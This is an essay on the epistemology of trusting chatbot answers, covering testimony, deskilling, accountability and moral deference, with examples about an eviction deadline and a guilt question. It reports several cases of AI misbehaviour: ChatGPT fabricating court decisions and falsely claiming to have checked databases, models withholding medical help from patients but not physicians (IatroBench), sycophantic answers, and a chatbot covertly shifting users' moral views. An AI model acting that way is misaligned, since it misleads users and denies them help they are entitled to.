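Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, argues that chatbots undermine all five of the methods he considers for judging claims found online. People trust established sources, but Magnus thinks a chatbot can't be an authority because it models text regardless of whether the text is true. People also trust writing that sounds expert, since humans tend to develop the style and the knowledge together, but an LLM can learn the style without the knowledge.

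A reader can still reject an absurd answer, but Magnus thinks she can't accept an answer just because it is plausible, since a chatbot doesn't distinguish guesses from assertions. Magnus also thinks that testing a chatbot on familiar topics doesn't make it safe to trust on unfamiliar ones. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about inductive risk, a widely discussed topic in philosophy of science, its answer could be quite good. It did badly on the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a closely related idea that only a handful of papers mention by that name. In one exchange it said that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. That leaves comparing several sources, but several chatbots are little better than one, and a reader who consults other sources anyway may not need the chatbot.

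Magnus's argument about authority seems too strong. Magnus believes a shop's website when it lists a product as out of stock, and this is reasonable because the website is usually right, even though it has no more concern for truth than a chatbot does. Magnus's better argument is that chatbots' reliability is uneven, so a single percentage is a poor guide to any one answer.

The examples are also old. Magnus submitted the paper in November 2023, and the philosophical example used ChatGPT 3.5. Now that some chatbots often decline to answer, a reader can learn something from the fact that one has answered. Magnus also pointed out that genuine citation requires consulting sources, for example by searching a library database. In 2023, two lawyers submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had checked legal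 databases, which it could not access.

Many chatbots can now search for pages and link to them. Joan can therefore use several of Magnus's methods again, applying them to the cited page instead of the chatbot. She can see whether a court or an anonymous blogger published it, and look for another page from an independent source. If she asked about her eviction deadline, she can check the date against the official text, though she might misread the statute.

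But the citation helps only if Joan opens it. The page may not support the answer, or may support it only for a different kind of notice. The chatbot may also have left out pages that disagree. If she never looks, the links only make the answer look more like an expert's. Magnus expects that people will often consult the chatbot and check nothing else.

Lackey's version of the total-evidence view runs into a similar difficulty. Lackey compares experts to expert witnesses, who advise a jury that then weighs their evidence, and says that laypeople can recognise good advisers partly by how clearly they explain things and how well they listen. But a chatbot can explain a wrong answer clearly and patiently, so Joan may understand the explanation and still have little idea whether it is true.

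### Does reliance erode the skill of overriding?

Overriding an AI's advice helps only people who can recognise when they have a good enough reason to do it. Lange worries that experts who keep deferring to AI will lose this skill, but expects the total-evidence view to reduce the danger, because experts who follow it must stay alert for reasons not to defer.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared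 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after, leaving out the first 100 at each centre after the change.

Before the change, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without the system, they did so in 22.4% of 648 patients. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained statistically significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

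Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had become less motivated and focused when the system was off. They cite an earlier experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies with AI. A loss of motivation and focus seems more plausible than forgetting, since the doctors averaged 27.6 years of experience and had used the system for only a few months. If so, their earlier performance may be easier to recover than a lost skill would be.

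But the system may not have caused the fall. Nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without exposure to AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, and the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start saw the largest falls, so part of the fall could be a return to normal after an unusually good period. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, hardly changed.

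With AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those 734 patients. This was still below the original 28.4%, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. In 20 earlier randomised trials, by contrast, AI had raised detection by 8.1 percentage points on average. Budzyń and colleagues think those trials may have exaggerated the benefit, because exposure to AI could have made doctors worse at the unassisted examinations used for comparison. Alternatively, busier clinics or different patients may have lowered detection in Poland whether or not the system was on.

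Evidence from other fields supports this but measures different things. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (June 2026) describes a randomised trial at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in which 52 software engineers completed a basic coding task. Those whom the researchers had prompted to use an AI assistant later averaged 50% on a quiz about what they had learned, against 67% for the others. They did especially badly on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to overrule an assistant. The trial measured how much they learned from one task and did not test whether they lost skills they already had. A 2018 study found that accountants who had used an automated system without AI for over a decade had forgotten how to do several routine tasks when they lost access to it. In the Scientific American article, Yuichi Mori, one of the colonoscopy researchers,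 says that the effect still needs confirming and that there is no established remedy.

Even a modest loss of skill would affect whether Joan should override the chatbot. Suppose she gets worse at reading official rules, so that they seem to her to contradict the chatbot in 4 of the 7 disagreements in which she is right and 5 of the 27 in which it is right. The ratio falls from 6.4 to about 3.1, and overriding the chatbot in those nine cases leaves her with one fewer right answer overall, instead of two more.

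The Polish study has weaknesses, but it poses a problem for Lange's view. The system only marked places to inspect, the doctors made the final judgment, and they regularly worked without it. If AI still made them worse at detection, telling people to treat its output as one reason among others may not be enough to keep them alert. Joan has no medical training, but she could similarly lose the habit of asking what she forgot to tell the chatbot.

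## The view that a trustworthy source must answer to the person relying on it

Suppose Joan gets the same eviction deadline from a lawyer and from her chatbot, and the two have equally good records on such deadlines. If the date is wrong, she can ask the lawyer to explain the mistake and blame the lawyer for it, but she can't sensibly blame the chatbot. On the two views discussed so far, this difference matters only if it affects how likely the date is to be right. On the third view, it matters in itself, because a trustworthy source has to answer to the person relying on it.

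### Giving one's word

The strictest form of this idea is the assurance view, whose defenders include Angus Ross, Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman. Moran's *Getting told and being believed* (2005) distinguishes believing a speaker from believing a statement. If Joan sees her neighbour come in with a dripping umbrella, she has evidence that it is raining, though he may not have meant to give her any. If he tells her that it is raining, he takes responsibility for the truth of what he says, and in believing him she accepts his word. Building on Ross, Moran argues that a speaker's freely given assurance is a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence. Hinchman describes telling as an invitation to trust. Moran doesn't think every assurance is enough to justify belief, since it can be a bad reason, for example if the neighbour has been asleep all day.

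In The Conversation, Mackenzie Graham applies this view to ChatGPT. You may rightly feel betrayed if a friend agrees to water your prize tulips and carelessly lets them die, but you can only be disappointed if an automatic sprinkler fails to come on. Graham argues that ChatGPT is like the sprinkler because it can't take responsibility for the truth of its output. It can produce false statements but can't lie, and it offers no assurance. Graham accepts that relying on it may still sometimes be justified. Joan may therefore use the chatbot, but she has to treat its answer as she would a thermometer reading and have grounds for thinking it accurate.

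The view is therefore less demanding than it first sounds, since it allows that the chatbot's answer can be very strong evidence. Without anyone's word for the date, Joan might still lose the care that the lawyer would take. The lawyer knows that Joan will act on the date, which gives her a reason to look it up or admit that she isn't sure. But care makes the date more likely to be right, so people who judge sources by their track records can count it too. Joan also loses someone who owes her an explanation afterwards, which matters to her but doesn't make the date more likely to be correct.

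Critics of the assurance view make a similar point with eavesdroppers. Another tenant, who received the same kind of notice on the same day, might overhear the lawyer's answer. The lawyer has given him no assurance and owes him no explanation, yet he seems to have as good a reason as Joan to believe the date. If so, the relationship between Joan and her lawyer isn't what justifies the belief.

### Learning from words

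Lackey imagines a woman whose brain lesion makes her mistake deer for horses. She is also a habitual liar, and she lies so consistently that whenever she thinks she has seen a horse, she says it was a deer. Her statements are right even though her beliefs are wrong, so a hiker who hears her could learn that there is a deer nearby. Lackey concludes that people learn from a speaker's words, which have to be reliable, and that the speaker need not know or even believe what she says. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka 2024) describes a similar case from Peter Graham. An alien called Alan wears lenses that invert all colours, and his language also inverts the colour words. The sky looks yellow to him, but "blue" is his word for yellow, so he correctly tells people on Earth that the sky is blue.

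If people can learn from a speaker whose beliefs are false, perhaps they can also learn from a chatbot that has no beliefs. Lackey's liar does give her word, which a chatbot can't do. But she is trying to deceive the hiker and deserves blame for it, and she is worth believing about the deer only because her errors and her lies reliably cancel out, not because she gave her word.

Lackey doesn't extend the point to machines. She reserves testimony for persons, who have intentions, desires and motives, as *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024) points out. If a speaker's state of mind makes so little difference to what a hearer can learn, this restriction looks more like a choice about how to use the word "testimony" than a reason to disbelieve chatbots.

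*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) takes a position in between, on which a language model inherits what people have testified but not the standing of someone who testifies. Many of the people who wrote the training text, such as housing charity staff who publish a guide to eviction, did take responsibility for it. But the paper predicts that training preserves the general patterns of a practice more consistently than it preserves who said something, where it came from and what counts against it. The charity's guide may warn that the rule changed in the spring, and the chatbot may repeat the old rule without the warning, which could give Joan the wrong deadline.

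### New categories for beliefs from AI

*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues that people's ordinary dealings with AI output already work like an exchange of testimony. Theories of testimony have trouble accommodating this. Freiman finds that they require a speaker who intends to testify, can be assessed as rational and responsible, and can be trusted in the full sense, and a chatbot meets none of these requirements. Freiman therefore proposes a separate category, AI-testimony. To qualify, the output must state or imply a claim, an AI must generate it with no other person directly involved, and the user must experience it much as she would experience a person telling her the same thing.

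This is a reasonable description but a poor guide to when Joan should believe the output. Under Freiman's definition, she gains knowledge by AI-testimony if these conditions hold and the claim is true. The definition doesn't include reliability, so a lucky guess about her deadline would count as knowledge. Ian Bell's thesis, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, adds that the category may be too narrow. In one example, a student generates several essays with chatbots and submits the best one. Her professor spots the fraud but still learns something about Soviet media from the essay. Because the student chose the essay, it may not qualify as AI-testimony.

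Iizuka instead classifies beliefs by what the user does with the output. A user who takes the output at face value treats the chatbot as a testifier, while one who corrects or reinterprets it treats the chatbot as an instrument, just as someone whose clock is set ten minutes fast reads 1:55 and concludes that it is 1:45. Iizuka noticed that ChatGPT, when translating philosophy into Japanese, often rendered "defeat" with a word for losing a contest. A translator who knows this can put in the right term. An instrument can be useful in this way even if its output is false, as long as its errors are stable.

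Joan could also correct for her chatbot's errors if it always gave the deadline from last year's law and she knew how the law had changed. But when a fact appeared only once or never in a model's training data, the model's errors about it are likely to be guesses, which she can't correct for.

For output that users take at face value, Iizuka gives a simple model. Let *a* be the chance that an answer is true, and *b* the chance that the user correctly judges whether it is. She believes the answers she judges to be true and ignores the rest. By Bayes' theorem, the share of her resulting beliefs that are true is:

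*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*))

If the chatbot is right 60% of the time and the user judges its answers correctly 90% of the time, about 93% of the beliefs she gets from it will be true. A mediocre source can therefore be quite useful to someone with good judgment. Iizuka doesn't claim that people judge chatbots this well, and they may not. If they followed this chatbot's right and wrong answers as often as participants did in Shaw and Nave's experiment, where the wrong answers were unusually tempting, only about 64% of the answers they followed would be right, compared with 60% if they believed everything.

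Bell doubts that new categories help much in deciding when to rely on AI, and suggests reasoning about an AI system as if it were a human testifier, while remembering that this is only a model. Bell takes the conditions for a good model from the philosopher of science Mary Hesse. The model and the thing it represents must share observable features, those features must account for whatever we want to learn about, and there must be no known difference between the two that would break that connection. Someone choosing between two human experts should look at their track records and biases, and the same advice applies to chatbots because they have both.

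Bell also lists things that people have and AI systems lack, including sincerity, having something to lose from a mistake, and being a proper target of resentment. The assurance view relies on these features. So Bell's method can help Joan compare two chatbots, but it can't settle whether she needs somebody to answer for what they tell her.

### Who else could give the guarantee?

If a chatbot can't give Joan its word, perhaps the people behind it can. People often think about technology this way. Freiman mentions the idea that a person who trusts a bridge is really trusting those who built and maintain it. With a chatbot, it is harder to say who those people are. Helen Nissenbaum calls this the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a harm, it may not be obvious whom to blame. Writers, engineers and the company that put the chatbot on its website all helped produce Joan's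 deadline, and none of them has thought about her case. Freiman leaves open how to divide the responsibility among them.

The developer is the obvious candidate to answer for an AI's advice. But when ChatGPT was new, OpenAI warned on its website that it "may be inaccurate, untruthful, and otherwise misleading at times", and a company that publishes such a warning is declining to give its word. A developer could offer compensation instead. For example, it might charge tenants £50 to work out a deadline and promise £5,000 to any tenant who loses her home because the date was wrong. If every such tenant claims, the company loses money unless this happens in fewer than one case in 100. The promise is therefore evidence that the company expects very few serious errors, and it gives the company a reason to prevent them. But this is ordinary evidence of reliability. Nobody at the company has vouched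 for Joan's date, and £5,000 probably wouldn't make up for losing her flat.

A hospital can do more by choosing a system for one task, testing it on its own patients and accepting responsibility for the choice. Joan could then trust the hospital to have chosen well, as she trusts it to buy accurate thermometers. But the hospital is vouching only for how the system performs in general, so Joan still needs to know whether her headache resembles the cases in the test.

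Somebody has to consider a particular answer before they can assure Joan that it is right. A doctor or lawyer who checks the chatbot's reply and passes it on as her own view is giving ordinary human testimony, and a licensing body can usually discipline her if she is careless. On a religious question, the person who checks the reply may also need an office that entitles her to answer. The assurance is only as reliable as the checking. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) discusses *Mata v. Avianca*, in which two lawyers submitted decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The court penalised the lawyers and their firm, but their full professional guarantee and the court's power to punish them had not ensured that the decisions were real.

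Fei Song's *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023) requires both reliable technology and trustworthy people and institutions around it. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, object that a network can treat a group unjustly even if every person in it means well and every machine is reliable. That is a good reason to examine the results of the whole network as well as its parts. For Joan's purposes, though, Song's combination seems sensible. Reliable technology makes the answer she gets likely to be true, and accountable people have reason to notice when the technology stops being reliable.

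### Three conditions on the exchange

Some writers ask for less than a guarantee. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) proposes that an AI system should assert or deny a claim only if it can present a certificate, meaning grounds that an auditor can check and the public can contest. Otherwise it should return "Undetermined". People remain responsible for what the system says. For Joan's deadline, the certificate might be the text of the provision and the date on her notice.

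Karnatak and colleagues give a fuller account of when a particular user has adequate grounds to rely on a particular answer, check it, contest it or leave it alone. They don't assume that the system has beliefs or intentions. They take accuracy for granted and add three conditions.

They call the first epistemic humility. The system must show the limits of its answer when the user is deciding whether to rely on it, and in a form she can act on. A message telling Joan that the deadline depends on when the notice arrived, and that she should check this, would qualify, but a standing notice that chatbots make mistakes would not. The system must also maintain the warning when the user asks follow-up questions. ChatGPT failed on both counts in the *Mata* case. It presented the invented decisions without a warning, then confirmed them when one of the lawyers asked. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues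 make a similar argument in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*. Following the philosopher Karen Jones, they argue that being trustworthy includes signalling what others can and can't rely on you for.

Epistemic access means the user can in practice inspect, question and contest the basis of the answer. A citation alone doesn't guarantee this. Being able to object is also of little use if the chatbot changes its answer after every objection, because it will then abandon right answers as readily as wrong ones.

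The remaining condition, resistance to epistemic injustice, comes from the philosopher Miranda Fricker's work on people whose word others discount out of prejudice. A system meets this condition if it gives the same information equal weight no matter who supplies it, and treats users without professional status as people who know things and whose need for guidance matters.

Karnatak and colleagues hold that all three are necessary and that strength in one can't make up for weakness in another. On their view, a system that warns users well but ignores what some of them know would fail, even with a high average score.

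### Are all three necessary?

IatroBench, a 2026 benchmark by Gringras, looks for harm from withheld medical help as well as from dangerous advice. It put 60 clinical scenarios to six leading models, ten times each. In 22 of the scenarios, Gringras presented the same facts either as a patient's question or as a physician's. The five models in this comparison gave more complete guidance to the physician. In one example, a psychiatrist received detailed instructions for safely reducing a medication dose, while a patient with the same problem received a general referral. The scenarios describe people who can't get a referral or have already tried one. An automated judge nevertheless found no harm from withheld help in 73% of the responses that a physician had rated as harmful.

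Karnatak and colleagues think this pattern raises concerns under all three conditions. The model helps a user less because she isn't a professional. Its answer doesn't disclose what was left out or explain how to challenge the refusal, and she can't tell whether the model lacks the information or is withholding it. They acknowledge that the benchmark directly shows only the difference in treatment, and that confirming the other two failures would take more evidence.

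The patient has a serious grievance, but her reliance on the advice may still be warranted. "See a doctor" may be true and sensible as far as it goes. She goes wrong if she concludes that there is nothing more to know, or that waiting for an appointment is her safest option. Her main problem is a lack of help rather than an unjustified belief.

Unequal treatment undermines warrant when it makes the answers less accurate. Suppose a chatbot takes a sudden headache less seriously when the user writes in informal English. Its overall score could still be excellent if most test questions were in formal English, and a user who writes informally would be relying on a record that doesn't apply to her. In such cases, the third condition requires checking accuracy separately for different kinds of user. Where accuracy is the same for everyone, the third condition looks more like a requirement of fairness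 than a condition of warranted reliance.

The other two conditions, humility and access, can sometimes replace each other. Suppose a chatbot gets 80 of 100 answers right and marks 25 as doubtful, including 18 of the 20 wrong ones. If Joan relies only on the other 75, she will be right 73 times, or 97% of the time, without opening a source. Now suppose the chatbot marks no answers as doubtful but always links to the official text. By reading the text, Joan catches the same 18 errors and mistakenly rejects the same 7 right answers, so she again relies on 75 answers, of which 73 are right. Her reliance seems as well grounded in the first case, with humility alone, as in the second, with access alone.

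Karnatak and colleagues argue that each condition is necessary because a system without it has a distinct defect. But a source can have a defect and still deserve belief. Their better argument, made in discussing *Mata*, is that users have little reason to check a source if the answer is stated with unwarranted confidence. So developers should usually provide both warnings and sources, even though a careful user might manage with only one of them.

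Warnings also have to mark the answers that are more likely to be wrong. If the chatbot in the example marked 25 answers at random, Joan could expect 60 of the remaining 75 to be right, or 80%, the same rate as if she had ignored the marks. Karnatak and colleagues call it misinformed deference when people pay attention to signals of reliability that mislead them, and telling these people to pay closer attention won't help.

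Users can also misread accurate warnings. AVA, which uses a collection of reports to answer questions, has served more than 2,200 professionals in 116 countries. When the collection held about 50 reports, AVA declined to answer between 40% and 70% of questions, and users thought it wasn't very capable because of this. After the collection grew to over 4,000 World Bank reports, it declined fewer than 10%, and users could begin to treat a refusal as information about the evidence. If Joan's chatbot declined half her questions, she might well switch to one that guessed at answers.

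### Obligations that come from a function

None of these conditions explains why a machine ought to meet them. Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp object more generally that lists of what makes AI trustworthy don't explain why anything belongs on them. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2023), they offer a single principle, that something is trustworthy to do a task to the extent that it is disposed to meet its obligations to do it. They reject the theory that trustworthiness requires goodwill, because people can sensibly ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy without thinking it has any. They also reject Katherine Hawley's theory that being trustworthy means avoiding unfulfilled commitments, because a car that refused every journey would have none, yet nobody would call it trustworthy.

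Kelp and Simion argue that a machine has obligations because it has functions. The heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood kept our ancestors alive. A heart that beats at the wrong rate is malfunctioning, so there is a way it ought to work. Artefacts can get functions from a similar history of success or from their design. Choi, in *The Trustworthiness of AI*, objects that having a function doesn't by itself create an obligation to fulfil it. Kelp and Simion answer that the obligation holds only when the thing is working normally in normal conditions, so a satnav that nobody has installed has no obligation to give directions.

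They even think that this may allow AI to betray people. They use Hawley's example of a colleague who always brings extra sandwiches to work. You may predict that he will bring them tomorrow, but you have no right to feel betrayed if he doesn't, because he never had an obligation to bring them. A system for detecting cancer, however, is supposed to detect cancer, so a patient is entitled to expect this of it, not merely to predict it. This captures part of the assurance view. But if the system misses her tumour, she still needs a person or an institution to complain to.

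A more serious problem is that a machine may have the wrong function. Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, thinks Simion and Kelp's account suits cancer-detection systems but doubts that it extends easily to others. YouTube's recommender is meant to keep people watching, and it could do that perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion reply that it would be trustworthy at keeping people watching, and that this is the right result.

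The reply is consistent, but it requires Joan to know which task she can trust her chatbot with. Its developer may have designed it to give accurate answers and also trained it on ratings from users, who tend to like agreeable answers. If a history of positive feedback can create a function, then pleasing her may be one of the chatbot's functions. A chatbot that tells her what she hopes to hear about her deadline would be trustworthy at pleasing her but untrustworthy about the law.

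Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), who write from within an AI developer (Google DeepMind and Google Research), are more specific about what the task should be. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, they want AI systems to show competence in each domain, behave as an honest and careful inquirer would, and make their claims falsifiable. A falsifiable answer comes with a record of the evidence and tools behind it, and states the conditions under which it would no longer hold. For example, Joan's chatbot might tell her that the date assumes she rents privately and received the notice on the 3rd. She can check both assumptions without legal training.

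Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that a model's account of its reasoning may be plausible but not match how it reached the answer, and that detailed explanations can make people overconfident. Having the model state its assumptions partly avoids the first problem. If Joan actually received the notice on the 5th, she has a reason to doubt the chatbot's date, however it arrived at it.

Marchal and colleagues also argue that no source is trustworthy entirely by itself. Human experts are credible partly because they face peer review and penalties for dishonesty, and AI systems need something comparable. They propose that the public help decide how much error is acceptable before a system works autonomously in medicine or law, and that there be a process for correcting and publicly retracting false outputs. This would fill a gap in Simion and Kelp's account, because someone other than the developer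 would help decide what a legal chatbot ought to do and how well. For example, a regulator could set a maximum error rate for chatbots' answers about eviction deadlines and check those answers against the statutes.

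## The view that some questions should not be settled by deference

A regulator has no statute against which to check what a chatbot tells Joan about her guilt. But even if she knew the chatbot's moral verdicts were reliable, it might be wrong for her to simply defer to them. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagined Google Morals, an app that answers moral questions as readily as Google Maps gives directions. Few people mind depending on a map, but Howell thinks there would be something wrong with simply deferring to Google Morals, even if its users knew it was reliable.

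Philosophers who share this reaction are called pessimists about moral testimony, and those who reject it are called optimists. Pessimists can accept that moral questions have true answers and that people can learn them by taking someone else's word. But they think a person who learns an answer this way still lacks something, and they disagree about what.

### What a verdict leaves out

Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, considers someone who wonders whether she may eat meat, asks a friend, and believes the friend's answer without hearing any reasons. Hills argues that this person may now know the answer but doesn't understand it. Understanding why an act is wrong means being able to follow an explanation and give one in your own words, move from the reasons to the conclusion and back, and do the same for a slightly different case. These abilities take practice, and nobody can pass them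 on just by stating the conclusion.

For Hills, an act has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him to does the right thing, but not because he owes it to his customers. So acting well requires understanding why the act is right, which a bare verdict doesn't supply. In *Skepticism about Pure Moral Deference*, McGrath (2026) defends a similar explanation of the unease about deference, against Williamson's suggestion that this unease is just a parochial preference for autonomy.

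Hills allows that people with poor moral judgment may do better to find a good adviser and follow the advice. Similarly, someone who can't stop after one glass of wine shouldn't try to copy a temperate person who drinks one and stops. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) goes further, arguing that even if a verdict brings only knowledge and not understanding, this is no reason to ignore it, because ignoring a reliable friend doesn't give anyone more understanding.

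Howell thinks understanding can't be the whole explanation. He describes Urkel, who has mastered moral theory but has no moral intuitions. Urkel asks Google Morals whether causing needless pain is bad and works out the rest from its answers. He can explain his judgments as well as anyone, yet he seems to lack something that Ursula has. Ursula is bad at explaining herself but reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it.

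Howell takes a virtue to be a reliable disposition to act, feel and believe in ways that fit together. A belief accepted on someone else's word doesn't come from such a disposition, and the feelings that fit it may be missing. If Google Morals tells a man that he should give to the needy, he may believe it and give the money, but resent doing so. He has acted rightly, and may even have been right to defer, but he hasn't acted out of generosity. Howell therefore places the fault in the agent rather than in the act of deferring. Hills replies that people who rely on their own intuitions may not care much either, and that trusting a good adviser could be a first step towards a better character. That seems right, and Howell claims only that deference doesn't guarantee the other parts of a virtue.

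### Finding a moral expert

McGrath also argues that even if some people have unusually good moral judgment, it is hard to find clear evidence of it before deferring to them. To test a moral adviser on a controversial question, someone would have to work out the answer by their own moral reasoning. They would have no independent check comparable to seeing whether an eclipse happens when an astronomer predicted it would. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* similarly suggests that moral deference looks suspicious because it is deference to an equal.

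Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* (2012) answers that the missing check counts just as much against Joan's own judgment, so it can't be a reason to prefer hers. People also accept what others say they saw, although they can't test anyone's eyesight without relying on their own. Joan only needs some reason to think that this adviser is more reliable than she is on this question. Howell adds that the difficulty of finding experts can't fully explain the problem, because deferring to one's earlier self also seems wrong. For example, a woman with amnesia might discover that she used to think abortion was wrong. She has no reason to suspect her earlier self of lying, but it would still be odd for her to adopt the belief on that basis.

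Joan can at least check whether a chatbot gives consistent answers. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports asking GPT-4o 1,000 times whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem, which would save several people but kill one. It answered yes 41.5% of the time and no 30.7%, and gave no clear answer or declined the rest of the time. If either yes or no is correct, at least 42% of its definite answers were wrong. Another model, o1-mini, answered yes 99.2% of the time, but consistent answers can still be wrong. Both models are now old. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar test that changes how the story is told but keeps the moral conflict the same. Joan could describe the death as if a friend were asking. If the verdict changed, she would have good reason to doubt it, but an unchanged verdict would be little evidence that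 it was right.

### When a friend is better placed

Sliwa's main argument for optimism is that people take moral advice all the time, and often should. An engaged couple wonder whether it is fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more for the wedding. They would benefit from a yes, so they ask a friend who has nothing to gain. A girl can't tell whether her friends are teasing or bullying a new classmate, and she knows she tends to make excuses for them. Other people need advice because they lack practice. Hills discusses an example from Karen Jones, in which Peter is committed to opposing sexism but often fails to recognise it. Jones thinks he should accept the judgment of women who see it more clearly.

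More reflection may be the worst response for someone who is biased, because she could talk herself out of good advice. Hills distinguishes advice, which the hearer assesses critically, from testimony, which she simply believes. Sliwa thinks this distinction doesn't separate the good cases from the bad ones.

Sliwa argues that moral deference often looks odd because of the examples people choose. A man who phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child is alarming because he doesn't already know, but given his ignorance, phoning is the best thing he can do. Giving up meat on a friend's word looks odd for a different reason: thoughtful people disagree about meat, and another friend might have said the opposite. Someone who bought a disputed Monet shouldn't just believe one of the experts either. Deference can also look odd when people ask for advice so that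 they will have someone to blame.

Hills and Howell both accept that deferring is often right, as these cases show. The remaining dispute is over whether a person loses something even when she is right to defer. Most of Sliwa's good cases also involve people who already care about fairness or kindness and need help applying it. Howell calls this derivative deference and finds it less troubling than foundational deference, in which someone takes on a value she didn't hold before. Sliwa is also cautious about many cases of foundational deference, because the new value is often controversial.

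### Three kinds of help with Joan's guilt

Suppose Joan's father complained of indigestion one evening, she told him to sleep it off, and he died of a heart attack the next day. A chatbot could give her facts, such as how often heart attacks feel like indigestion and how much prompt treatment tends to help. It could offer considerations, for example that people usually deserve blame only for what they could reasonably have foreseen, or that regret is different from guilt. Or it could give a verdict and tell her she is not to blame.

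Pessimists object mainly to accepting a bare moral verdict on trust. They have little objection to relying on others for facts, though Howell allows that even this may be irresponsible when a great deal is at stake. Hills also has no objection if Joan takes considerations from the chatbot and assesses them for herself. Joan is doing her own moral thinking if she can see why it matters what she could have foreseen. But if she relies on the chatbot for the claim that it matters, she is deferring about a moral principle, which may be worse than deferring about her particular case.

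Sliwa's point about bias applies strongly to Joan, who may be judging herself more harshly than she would anyone else. But a friend who knew her father might remember that he always refused to see a doctor, whereas the chatbot has only Joan's account. If she leaves out his refusals, its verdict will reflect her bias. The chatbot may also tend to tell users what they want to hear. So one of Sliwa's best reasons for trusting a friend is a weaker reason for trusting a chatbot.

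Hills's argument about moral worth also has less force than usual, because Joan is judging something she has already done. It matters more if she then asks whether she owes her mother an apology. Howell's argument fits the case better. Joan could accept the chatbot's word that she isn't to blame but still feel guilty because she can't see why it is true. Understanding would also help her the next time a relative feels unwell. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa criticises Hills's account of understanding for leaving out the importance of first-hand experience. Someone who has been through a similar loss may help Joan understand things that an explanation alone would not.

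An adviser who offers only considerations can still steer a person by choosing which ones to mention. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments and four with a control chatbot. The first chatbot moved their judgments in the intended direction, whether stricter or more lenient, and the effect was larger two weeks later. Participants didn't notice the attempt to persuade them and found both chatbots equally convincing. The study is small, but it suggests that a person can talk a question through and still reach the judgment somebody else intended.

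### How often people ask for a verdict

Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, counted how often people ask chatbots for something like a verdict on subjective personal questions. They call this using the model as an oracle, and pair each oracle role with an alternative that leaves more of the judgment to the user. Joan might phrase her requests in either way:

| Task | Oracle role | Alternative |
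|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: "Is my mother angry with me?" | Contextualizer: "What might her silence mean?" |
| Judging right and wrong | Evaluator: "Do I deserve to feel guilty?" | Deliberator: "What bears on whether I do?" |
| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: "Should I apologise?" | Strategist: "What could I do?" |
| Expressing oneself | Ghost-writer: "Write her a letter." | Editor: "Make my letter clearer." |

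An LLM sorted about 68,000 prompts from two public collections and 140,834 that 52 people donated from their own chat histories. It used nine labels, and its choices matched those of two human annotators 72% and 74% of the time. Most of the public prompts weren't personal questions of this kind. But when people asked about right and wrong, or about their own or others' motives, more than 90% of their prompts in both public collections took the oracle form, compared with about 45% when they were choosing what to do.

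In the donated prompts, which run from December 2022 to August 2026, the odds that a given donor's personal question took the oracle form rose by about 40% a year. A donor who used it for half of these questions one year would use it for about 58% the next. But the oracle share of everything the donors asked didn't change significantly, partly because they made fewer ghost-writing requests. They also sent about twice as many messages each year, so the number of oracle requests still grew quickly. WildChat, the larger public collection, showed no significant change in the overall share between April 2023 and May 2024.

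Only 12 of the 52 donors correctly named their most frequent role. When an oracle role was among a donor's three most common, the donor left it out or ranked it near the bottom 49% of the time, compared with 19% for the other roles. Some may have misunderstood the descriptions, but 51 accepted the analysis of their prompts as accurate. Nineteen said they wanted to use AI less in this way. The donors were regular users willing to upload their chats, so other people may behave differently.

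The counts show that people often ask for verdicts, but Cheng and colleagues didn't measure what users did with the answers, so we can't tell from the counts how often people defer. They also make no claim about which questions people may reasonably outsource. Joan could ask for a verdict and then argue with it. Sliwa's engaged couple would also count as oracle users if they typed their question into a chatbot, even though asking an impartial adviser was sensible.

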